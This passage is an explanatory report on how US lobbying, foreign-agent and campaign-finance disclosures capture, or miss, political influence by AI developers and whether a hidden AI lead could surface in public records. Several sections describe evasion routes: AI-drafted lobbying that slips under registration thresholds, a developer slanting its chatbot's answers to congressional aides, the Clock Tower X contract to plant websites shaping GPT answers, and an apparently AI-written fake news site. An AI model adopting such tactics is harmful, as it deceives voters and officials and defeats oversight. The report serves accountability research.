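Registration is due within 45 days, and reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. If a lobbyist meets a senator on January 2, the report covering it is due by April 20, 108 days later. A meeting on March 31 goes in the same report, due only 20 days later. Readers can't tell the two apart because the report doesn't give meeting dates.

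### What the AI developers reported

In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on federal lobbying, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000 (Fortune, 2026). Both spent record amounts in the second quarter, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Nvidia spent $1.25 million that quarter and Meta spent $5.99 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

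Two reports give different totals for third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined total at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts it at nearly $6 million.

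The Project On Government Oversight figures imply about $6.1 million in lobbying spending for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. Double counting may explain the difference. A company must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total, and those firms also report the money as income, so adding up both sets of reports counts it twice.

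The most informative part of a lobbying report is its list of subjects. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists a dozen numbered bills, along with the annual defence bill and the federal budget. The company lobbied on export controls, energy for AI, military procurement, the effects of AI on jobs, and distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

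A reader could conclude that Anthropic wanted to influence who can buy advanced chips, who can copy its models and how quickly it can get electricity. A developer with a large unreleased AI lead would probably care about all three, but so would one that was slightly ahead or one that was behind and hoped to catch up.

Anthropic didn't have to report whether it supported or opposed any of these bills, or how it divided its $1.97 million among them. On the MATCH Act, for example, it wrote only that its lobbyists had worked on "matters related to export controls". It named its seven lobbyists but not the officials they met, as the law allows.

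The list of government bodies that lobbyists contacted can mislead too. Anthropic reported lobbying on military procurement and on its acceptable-use policy, and Bloomberg Government described the company as caught up in a dispute over the military's use of its AI. Yet the defence department isn't on Anthropic's list. Its lobbyists may have raised the subject only with Congress and the White House. Other employees may have dealt with the department, or an existing contract may have required the conversations, in which case they don't count as lobbying contacts.

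Some lobbying reports are much vaguer. On the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI described its computer-industry issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under the official guidance, filers should give enough detail to tell the public what the specific issues were. But the congressional offices that publish the guidance must leave enforcement of the law to federal prosecutors in Washington.

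A new lobbying subject can still be a useful clue. Gold reported that AI laboratories were discussing antitrust with officials in the third quarter. They might have been planning acquisitions, complaining about a competitor, or asking permission to cooperate with one another on safety. A journalist or congressional aide who noticed the change could ask which it was.

Outside firms list their own lobbyists, so readers have to combine many reports to find everyone lobbying for a developer. Issue One, a political reform group, did this for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and counted 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies. Those firms may know more about the companies' competing plans than any reader of the register.

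Lobbying spending alone is a poor sign of an AI lead. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Congress was considering at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. These are sufficient reasons for Anthropic's lobbying budget to grow, regardless of any unreleased models.

### Influence that the reports leave out

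Once a company has registered, it must estimate the cost of all its lobbying, including work by people who aren't lobbyists. The register therefore gives a more complete record of the spending than of the people who do the work.

| What a registered developer does | What appears in its quarterly report |
|---|---|
| The chief executive meets senators but spends only 5% of the quarter lobbying | The cost, within the total, but not the chief executive's name |
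| An adviser plans the lobbying but contacts nobody | The cost, within the total, but not the adviser's name |
| The developer buys advertisements urging voters to call Congress | Usually nothing about the cost of the advertising space |
| It funds a think tank that publishes favourable research | Usually nothing |
| It gives a government agency cheap AI tools | Nothing |

Executives can do a lot of lobbying without meeting the 20% test. A chief executive who works 50 hours a week could spend nine of them lobbying, every week, and stay below 20%. For a developer with an unreleased AI lead, the chief executive's lobbying may be the most important, since the chief executive may be one of the few people who know about the lead.

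Some companies choose to report under tax-law definitions of lobbying instead. Their totals include state lobbying and campaigns aimed at the public but may leave out contacts with some federal officials, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

Coalitions can hide a developer's role in lobbying. If several companies form a group to lobby, the register lists the group as the client. The group must name any company that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter and helps direct the lobbying. A company that only contributes money can stay off the group's registration, but if it is registered itself, its own lobbying total must include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying.

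Companies can gain influence without any lobbying contact by offering the government free or nearly free products. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their AI to federal agencies for $1. The low price benefits the government, but its staff may come to depend on the tools, and the developers may learn what agencies need before their competitors do. Companies can also build similar ties when their executives take government roles. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and the software company Palantir part-time officers in a new reserve unit that advises on technology.

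In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to list all the ways AI companies influence their regulators. They identified 27 mechanisms, including research funding, publicity campaigns and jobs for former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The two most common kinds were shaping public debate and breaking the law or interpreting it contentiously, neither of which a lobbying register is designed to record. All the instances came from news reports, so the study can't show how much influence goes unnoticed. The researchers also didn't try to measure how much any of this influence changed government decisions.

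Lobbying totals also leave out election spending, including the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterms (Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026)).

### When an AI system does the lobbying

Because the Act defines a lobbyist as an individual, an AI system can't be one. Its messages might still be lobbying contacts, since the definition covers any electronic communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. If an employee reads and sends an email that the system wrote, she has probably made the contact herself. If she tells the system to win support for a bill and it writes to 300 congressional offices on its own, it's less clear who made the contacts. A court might well attribute the emails to her, but the definitions in the guidance don't mention AI.

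Even if every message counts as hers, AI could bring her below the 20% threshold. Suppose she works 500 hours a quarter and spends 160 of them preparing arguments and 40 meeting officials, so lobbying takes up 40% of her time. If an AI system cuts the preparation to 20 hours, she can attend the same meetings with the same material, but lobbying takes up only 12% of her time. If nobody else at the company meets the threshold, the company doesn't have to register.

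Large developers are unlikely to disappear from the register this way, because one full-time lobbyist would be enough to keep them on it. But they could leave subjects out, because under the guidance the list of issues covers the work of lobbyists, not of other people who do some lobbying. If a developer's seven lobbyists worked on export controls while its chief executive and an AI system pressed Congress to weaken merger law, the developer would have to include the cost of the merger lobbying in its total, but it could apparently leave merger law off the list.

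Reported spending would also become a worse guide to how much lobbying the company does. If 100 analysts cost $5 million a quarter and an AI system can replace them for $20,000 of computing, reported spending falls by $4.98 million while Congress receives just as much material. The guidance gives salaries, overheads and payments to suppliers as examples of lobbying costs. A developer would presumably have to count its computing as well, but it would be hard to price an hour's use of a system it has never sold.

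If a congressional aide asks a developer's free chatbot to compare two bills, the answer probably isn't a lobbying contact, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act excludes written replies to an official's request for specific information. A developer that adjusted those answers to favour one bill could reach many offices without contacting them directly.

Officials would still notice if a developer sent them a very large number of messages, and many important requests need a meeting. The public can request federal agencies' emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law doesn't apply to Congress.

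### Do lobbyists follow the rules?

Congress requires its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check compliance every year. GAO takes a random sample of about 100 quarterly reports and asks the lobbyists for evidence. In recent audits, more than 90% of newly registered lobbyists had filed their first report as required, and most could document the income or spending they had reported. The most common serious problem, found in roughly a fifth of reports, was failure to properly disclose a lobbyist's previous government job.

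These results suggest that the figures for registered companies are fairly reliable. They don't show how many people lobby without registering, because GAO draws its sample from existing reports and isn't required to look for anyone who never filed. Such an audit would miss an employee who wrongly decided that her AI-assisted lobbying took up less than 20% of her time.

Breaking the Act can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, or up to five years in prison if done knowingly and corruptly. Prosecutors seldom seek these penalties and spend most of their effort asking late filers to send in missing reports.

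### Working for a foreign interest

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has no spending threshold and no time test, so a single unpaid meeting can be enough to require registration. A person must register if they do certain work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. The work includes trying to influence American policy or public opinion, giving political advice, handling publicity, raising money and representing the principal before officials. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual abroad.

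Foreign agents must register within ten days of agreeing to do the work, and attach the contract. Every six months they must report what they did, which officials they contacted, and the money they received and spent. They must also send the Justice Department copies of any material they distribute to the public. Readers can therefore learn much more about a small publicity firm working for a foreign ministry than about Anthropic's lobbying.

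The exemptions are broad, covering diplomats, lawyers who openly represent clients in court, academic and scientific work, and private, nonpolitical trade. Someone who works for a foreign company can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary.

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct similar to traditional espionage by foreign governments. She told the department's FARA staff to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. But in civil cases the department can ask a judge to order compliance, not to impose a fine. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in a case against the casino developer Steve Wynn that the government can't force someone to register after their work for the foreign principal has ended. Someone who kept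 a short campaign secret until it was over might therefore face neither prosecution nor an order to register.

The department also proposed new rules in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. They would have required officials to consider all the circumstances, including a foreign government's influence over the work, before accepting that the work mainly served a commercial interest. American companies that do business with foreign states would have found it harder to predict whether the exemption applied to them.

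### Clock Tower X

A FARA filing in September 2025 revealed one attempt to influence AI systems. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered after the advertising group Havas hired it to work for the Israeli government. The contract was worth $6 million over four months.

Most of the work was ordinary publicity, much of it aimed at young Americans on sites such as TikTok and YouTube. But the contract also required the firm to create websites and other material that would affect how GPT models framed their answers. Chatbots learn from web pages and search them for information, so publishing enough suitable pages may change their answers. Journalists found the filing and reported the plan within weeks.

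The register worked well here, since it showed the client, the price and an unusual method that readers of the websites probably wouldn't have guessed. It couldn't show whether the campaign changed any chatbot's answers, which outsiders would have to test themselves.

FARA applied because Clock Tower X was working for a foreign government. An American company that paid for the same websites to promote its own interests would not have had to file anything under the Act. An AI developer wouldn't need the websites, since it could change its own chatbot's answers without a contract or an outside firm.

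### Developers with foreign investors or customers

State-backed funds from the Gulf have invested in leading American AI developers. Whether a developer counts as a foreign agent depends on whether it does political work at a foreign state's request or under its direction, or whether the state pays for much of that work. Accepting a foreign state's investment or selling AI to its government doesn't by itself make a developer a foreign agent.

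Suppose a Gulf state's fund owns 10% of a developer, and the state wants the United States to allow more chip exports to the region. If the developer lobbies for this because it plans to build a data centre there, it is probably acting for itself. If it lobbies at the state's request, it may have to register as a foreign agent, even if it also expects to profit. The same lobbyist might hold the same meetings in both cases, so officials would need to see the messages between the developer and the state to tell the difference.

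The Lobbying Disclosure Act can reveal a large foreign investor even when FARA doesn't apply. A developer that registers must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of it, and must trace that ownership through parent companies. A fund with 10% would normally not be named unless it helped pay for or direct the lobbying.

### The UK and EU registers

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on July 1, 2025. Anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics must register within 28 days of making the arrangement. Stricter rules apply to almost any kind of work for Russia or Iran. An American developer can lobby British ministers for itself without registering, but it must register if the US government directs the lobbying.

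Britain's ordinary lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients. A developer that lobbies through its own employees does not appear on it, although government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations.

Organisations that want to meet European commissioners or their senior officials generally have to join the EU's Transparency Register and report their annual spending on lobbying within broad ranges. They must also include indirect work such as publicity campaigns and commissioned research, which American lobbying reports usually leave out.

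The European Commission separately publishes who met its commissioners and senior officials, when, and about what, normally within two weeks of the meeting. If a developer met a commissioner on January 2, the public could learn about it by mid-January, though the entry may describe the subject in only a few words.

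## What campaign-finance reports show

A developer that can't persuade the officials it lobbies can help elect different ones. Federal law makes large gifts to campaign committees public, and spending on campaign advertisements public within days. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters could see which AI executives and investors were funding the largest industry network, but much less about who was funding its main rival, and nothing about how either side used AI.

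### What committees must report

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes campaign-finance reports for congressional and presidential elections. In 2026 an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and companies may not give to candidates. Individuals and companies may give unlimited sums to super PACs, which are committees that fund independent expenditures, but a company with federal contracts may not. Its executives may still give their own money.

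A super PAC must list everyone who gives it more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date and amount. It must also ask individual donors for their occupation and employer, so a reader can usually tell when a donor works for an AI developer.

| Report | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Registration | Within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year |
| Regular reports in an election year | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 31, unless the committee files monthly |
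| Regular reports in other years | July 31 and January 31, unless the committee files monthly |
| Pre-election report, for quarterly filers with new spending on that contest | 12 days before the vote, covering money up to the 20th day before |
| Post-election report, after a general election | 30 days after the vote |
| 48-hour report | Within 48 hours of spending $10,000 or more on one contest |
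| 24-hour report | Within 24 hours of spending $1,000 or more on one contest in the last 20 days |

The 24-hour and 48-hour reports list the amount spent, the firm that received it, and the candidate the committee supported or opposed, but not the committee's donors. Voters can therefore learn quickly that a committee has attacked a candidate but may not learn who funded it until much later. The last report on donors before the November 3, 2026 election covered gifts through October 14. A quarterly filer that received $5 million on October 15 didn't have to name the donor until December 3.

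### The two AI networks

Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national AI standard in place of state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both run separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That is less than half of the $180 million or more that the industry and its investors gave to political groups. Some of the money went to nonprofits and state races, and some was not spent.

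Leading the Future's main backers were publicly known months before its first filing. Fortune (2025) named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on August 26, 2025. According to the filings in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million on August 22. Official confirmation came in the first filing, which Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) described on January 30, 161 days after those gifts.

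Andreessen and Horowitz gave the same amounts again on February 11, and this time the gifts were disclosed within 63 days (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026)). The earlier gifts took longer to appear mostly because quarterly filers report only twice in a year without a federal election. A developer that wanted to delay disclosure as long as possible would give in July of an odd-numbered year.

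Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025. They and the two investors supplied about $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed counts for the network.

The filings also helped check the network's claims. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows only $75.5 million reaching the main committee by the end of March. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Some pledges may never be paid. The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but in October *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Brockman would not give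 the rest of the $50 million.

A filing can show who employs Brockman, but not whether he gave on his own behalf or to serve the company. Obsolete reports that OpenAI told Wired it had given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI. Nothing in the filings contradicts that, but OpenAI stands to benefit if the network succeeds, whoever pays for it.

### The New York primary

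The most expensive fight was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. According to Sataua, all outside groups together spent more than $40 million, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

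Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and Bores lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, on the losing side, spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. With so much other money in the race, nobody can work out from the reports how many votes either network moved.

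The networks may have cared more about other politicians than about Bores. An analyst in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) pointed out that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and thought the spending was largely a message to candidates considering a position on regulation. If so, the spending would mainly affect which bills legislators decide not to introduce, and campaign-finance reports don't record that.

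Voters knew a good deal about the campaign against Bores. The January and April filings had identified the people behind Leading the Future, and the 48-hour and 24-hour reports showed its spending as it happened. The day before the vote, the radio station WYSU (2026) reported that the network had already spent $23.5 million on dozens of races.

The money supporting Bores was harder to trace, because much of it probably came through a nonprofit. Even direct gifts to super PACs could be disclosed too late for voters, since a quarterly filer could wait until July 15 to report anything it received after June 3. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in mid-July that one of Public First's super PACs had raised about $3.4 million that quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees.

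### The general election

After the primaries, the AI networks spent much less. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million, its most on any close race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican, in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost by 51.1% to 46.7% to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Montana, the network spent $590,428 on a Republican House candidate, who also lost. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican, although Public First had spent more than three times as much.

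Publicity about political spending can help opponents respond in time, as in the South Carolina race, where Andrews could use the industry's support for Graham as an argument against him during the campaign. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a poll that suggests why this might work. About three-quarters of likely voters in three states said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. But a super PAC that favours tougher regulation commissioned the poll, and Andrews was running in a year when many Republicans lost.

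### Four ways to hide a donor or delay the name

A nonprofit is the simplest way to hide a donor. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which may take part in politics and needn't publish its donors. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that it had given its three super PACs $24.3 million. The super PACs name Public First Action as the donor, as the law requires, but most of that money can't be traced any further.

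The public knows that Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million because Anthropic chose to announce it. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu says Anthropic restricted an initial $20 million to educating the public about AI policy. The election money must therefore have come from other donors, and the nonprofit has revealed only that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

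A gift that can't be spent on elections can still help a nonprofit spend more on them. To keep its tax status, the nonprofit must not make elections its main activity, and many lawyers take this to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. By that standard, if it spends $40 million from one donor on education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections.

Transfers between committees leave donors' names on the record but make them harder for voters to find. Leading the Future buys almost no advertising itself. Koltai found that it had passed $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An advertisement names the committee that paid for it, so a viewer who sees either name has to look up that committee's filings and then Leading the Future's to find Andreessen or Brockman.

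The advertisements often don't reveal the donors' interest. Think Big promoted a Democrat in Utah as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior", but neither advertisement mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air an advertisement for the Texas candidate, Chris Gober, who won his primary.

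A donor can also conceal their identity by giving through a newly formed company. In 2011 W Spann LLC, formed only weeks earlier, gave $1 million to a super PAC supporting Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, then dissolved before the gift became public. Edward Conard, a former colleague of Romney's, came forward as the donor after reporters began asking about it. Most American shell companies no longer have to tell the Treasury who owns them, so investigators would now have even less information to start with.

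No similar gift to the AI networks is publicly known, but they have paid their suppliers through new companies. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's article, reports that American Mission paid $17.4 million to a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered expenses ranging from advertising space to consulting. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the arrangement hid the firms that did the work. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal.

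These suppliers may matter more than the donors in a search for an unreleased AI lead. If an AI developer's system chose which voters to reach and wrote the messages, a payment for that service would be one of the few places the developer's name could appear. The name would not appear if the report listed only a single payment to Lantern for "consulting".

The other method is to start raising money just after a reporting period closes, which can let a committee spend throughout an entire campaign before it has to name any donors. In Alabama's special Senate election in December 2017, a new super PAC called Highway 31 spent more than $4 million and didn't have to report its donors until January. They included two national Democratic super PACs.

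Late in the 2026 campaign, Leading the Future's network added Building the Future, a committee that supports candidates who favour data centres. It began running advertisements in mid-October, just as the last pre-election reporting period was ending. Citation Needed shows it spending $2.5 million and lists no money raised. The delay in disclosure probably hid little, because reporters already knew which network the committee belonged to. If an unfamiliar committee had used the same timing, voters would have known only its name.

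### A commission without enough members

The FEC needs at least four of its six seats filled to open an investigation or penalise anyone, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. It has had fewer than four members since the spring of 2025, and only two for much of that time. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on December 7, 2026 that the Senate was expected to vote that evening on two more members. The FEC can't enforce the law until they take office.

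President Trump chose the two nominees in February, but the responsible Senate committee didn't approve them until December 1, four weeks after the election (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). In the meantime, the FEC built up more than 300 enforcement cases, including the complaint about the Delaware companies. About a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

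FEC enforcement decisions need four votes, so with only four members, the two Democrats and two Republicans would have to agree every time. Commissioners have often failed to agree even with all six seats filled. In 2016 they split three to three over whether to pursue the W Spann gift, and the FEC dropped the case.

Committees kept filing reports while the FEC was short of commissioners, and its staff kept publishing them and asking about missing data, so the shortage does little to hide donors who follow the rules. It does help those who break the rules, because a committee that left out a donor in 2026 could expect no penalty before the election and perhaps none afterward.

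### The same dollar with a better system behind it

Suppose a committee normally wins one extra vote for every $500 it spends, and a developer's unreleased system cuts that to $100. A $1 million campaign then wins 10,000 extra votes instead of 2,000, but the committee reports $1 million in spending either way. If it needs only 2,000 extra votes, it can spend $200,000 instead of $1 million and attract less attention.

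A developer might instead let a committee use its system for free. The committee would normally have to report that as a contribution, valued at the usual market price. But an unreleased system is as hard to price here as in a lobbying report, and the developer could reasonably value it like an ordinary AI subscription.

Election results would not show the difference either. Committees like to publish their success rates, which depend heavily on the races they choose. Fairshake, the crypto-funded super PAC network that was the model for Leading the Future, backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Together, the crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive general-election races called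 by the morning after the vote (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

To check whether a committee's money affected election results, an analyst would have to compare those results with forecasts made before the money arrived. If a committee backs 50 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 10 who have an even chance, it should expect 52 or 53 wins even if its money changes nothing. Close races are more informative, but there are few of them. If an AI system raised the chances of the committee's candidates from 50% to 60% in each of 20 close races, which would be a very large effect, the committee would win about 12 instead of 10. A committee whose spending had no effect would still win 12 or more about a quarter of the time.

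The 2026 results give no sign that either network had such a system. The results are weak evidence about what AI can do in elections, because neither network's filings show whether it used a developer's best models.

### The Wire by Acutus

Political influence doesn't have to go through a committee. Barnett's example of an AI company that apparently paid for a news site attacking its critics comes from Johnston's April 2026 investigation, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Johnston works for the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. The evidence connects the site to a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund, a looser connection than Barnett's description implies. It doesn't show that OpenAI itself paid for anything.

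The investigation began when Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen at The Wire by Acutus. Chen wanted comments on an AI bill in Tennessee, offered only a written interview, and had already chosen the headline. Johnston could find no sign that Chen existed, and an AI-writing detector classified the email as machine-generated.

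The site had launched on December 29, 2025 and had published 94 articles without naming an author or editor. The same program classed 69% of them as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. Such programs can be wrong, but Johnston also had better evidence. The site's public code contained a button for generating a story and a field of suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". Its database recorded how long people spent on each article, and they typically published it 10 seconds after resolving the last problem the software had flagged.

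Johnston then looked for the site's owner. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site's articles often favoured Novus's clients. One client was Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. The site's articles on AI took positions similar to the super PAC's.

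Each link is plausible, but Johnston did not document any payment from Leading the Future or OpenAI to Novus or the site. Hynes could have run the site for other clients, since only about 15% of its articles were about AI. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future distanced themselves from the site, which stopped publishing after the story appeared. OpenAI's denial to Wired was about the super PAC and its nonprofit, not the site.

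Campaign-finance reports played little part in the discovery, and might not have helped much. Election law generally exempts news and commentary unless a party, candidate or political committee controls the outlet. Articles that praise or attack a politician without urging a vote often don't have to be reported either. A separate rule covers television and radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election, but it doesn't cover websites.

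If a super PAC had paid for the site, it would have had to report the payment, though perhaps only as one to a consultant who then hired Novus. A nonprofit would have had to list at most its five highest-paid contractors, on a tax return due months after the year ended.

The Wire by Acutus had almost no readers, so it's poor evidence that AI-written news can sway an election. Its operators made it easy to catch by leaving their working tools in the public code and sending a fake reporter to an organisation that had good reason to be suspicious. Even so, nobody exposed the site for nearly four months. A developer with a much better system could hide the code, write more convincing articles and avoid contacting its critics.

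## Whether separate reports would be combined in time

Trading records, merger filings, lobbying reports and donor lists go to different offices. An unreleased AI lead might explain everything a developer had filed, but only someone who read several of these records together could see that.

### One lead, two calendars

Suppose a privately held developer gains a large internal lead on January 1, 2027, and acts on it the same day. It bets on other companies' shares through cash-settled swaps. It licenses a rival's technology and hires the rival's engineers. It pays advisers who plan its political strategy but don't contact officials, and it gives money to a political nonprofit.

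A second developer with the same lead uses more conventional methods. It buys more than 5% of a listed company, buys the rival outright, hires registered lobbyists and gives to a super PAC.

The table shows the latest due date for each first record, ignoring holidays. It assumes that the rival is private and that neither developer had federal contracts or an earlier lobbying registration. It leaves out the developers' own tax returns, which the tax authorities must keep confidential.

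| Step taken on January 1, 2027 | First record held by any authority | First record the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-settled swaps | January 2, in a swap database | January 2, but without the developer's name |
| More than 5% of a listed company's shares | January 2, in the audit trail, under a customer number | January 8, on Schedule 13D |
| Licensing the rival's technology and hiring its staff | January 21, on a state's list of new employees | None required |
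| Buying the rival | The day the companies file, at least 30 days before closing | None required |
| Advisers who contact no officials | None | None |
| Registered lobbyists | February 15 | February 15 |
| Gift to a political nonprofit | May 15, 2028, without the developer's name | May 15, 2028, without the developer's name |
| Gift to a super PAC | July 31, 2027 | July 31, 2027 |

The swaps hide the first developer from the public better than from the SEC. Dealers identify both parties when they report a swap, but the audit trail for share trades has only a customer number. An SEC analyst might therefore find the developer's name sooner than if the developer had bought the shares.

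The list of new employees is unlikely to help anyone notice that one AI company has absorbed another. Employers must report each new hire to a state agency within 20 days, mainly so that officials can collect child support, and the people who use the list have no reason to look for this.

None of these rules would have put the first developer's name in a public record by the end of 2027. A reader could learn of the second developer's shareholding by January 8, its lobbyists by February 15 and its political gift by July 31, 211 days after it began.

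Small changes to the scenario would move these dates a lot. If the second developer stopped buying at 4.9% of the company, its stake would first appear in a 13F on May 15, after 134 days, or after 409 days if it had never filed a 13F before. In an election year, the super PAC would have to name its donor by April 15. The nonprofit's tax return is due 500 days after the gift, and the nonprofit can ask for a six-month extension.

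Even the purchase of the rival might never appear in a public filing. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the FTC publishes a notice when it ends a waiting period early at the companies' request. A developer that wanted secrecy could avoid this notice by waiting the full 30 days.

### What the agencies may tell one another

The merger agencies can't make a premerger filing public except in a court case or administrative proceeding. In early 1984, four state attorneys general asked the FTC for information about Texaco's merger with Getty Oil, and the FTC replied that it had no authority to share it (OpenJurist's *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*). Two federal appeals courts agreed with the FTC in 1985. Since 2025, Washington and Colorado have required some companies with business there to send the state a copy of their federal premerger filing.

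It is less clear whether the FTC could show a merger filing to the SEC. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) noted that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division refused to let merger filings leave the department, and said one court ruling might imply that other federal agencies couldn't have them. But the opinion was about shipping agreements, and on those it concluded that federal agencies may share information unless Congress has clearly forbidden it. Merger officials could instead ask the companies for permission to share a filing, although the request might alert the developer.

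Only the SEC and the bodies that regulate trading can access audit-trail data, and they may use it only for surveillance and regulation. An FTC lawyer reviewing a developer's purchase of a turbine manufacturer therefore can't search it for the developer's trades in shares of turbine manufacturers. Form PF is confidential too, though the SEC may share it with other federal agencies that agree to protect it.

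Even the two market regulators hold separate records. Dealers report a swap on one company's shares under SEC rules, but a swap on a broad share index under CFTC rules. A developer that used swaps to bet against individual software companies and to hedge with a broad share index would have part of its position in each agency's records.

The SEC and CFTC tried to improve how they share information with their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) of March 11, 2026. They agreed to share data on request, compare emerging risks and work on common analytical tools. They also promised to complete the confidentiality arrangements that would let each agency read the other's swap databases directly. However, the agreement isn't binding, and each agency decides what to share. An official who receives confidential information generally needs the other agency's written consent to pass it to a third party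 such as the FTC.

The SEC has had a similar agreement with the Antitrust Division since 2020, but it is about competition in the securities industry. An AI developer buying a rival would be outside its main purpose.

No federal body appears to have the job of searching all these records for signs that a company is gaining power. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, comes closest. Its members include the heads of the SEC, the CFTC and the bank regulators, but not those of the FTC or the FEC. Its task is to find threats to the financial system, and a developer that trades with its own cash may not pose one.

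A congressional committee could collect more than any of these agencies, because both the merger law and the SEC–CFTC agreement make exceptions for Congress. It could also subpoena the developer and its banks. But a committee usually begins with a suspicion, as the senators who investigated Renaissance's options did.

### How far AI moves during a reporting lag

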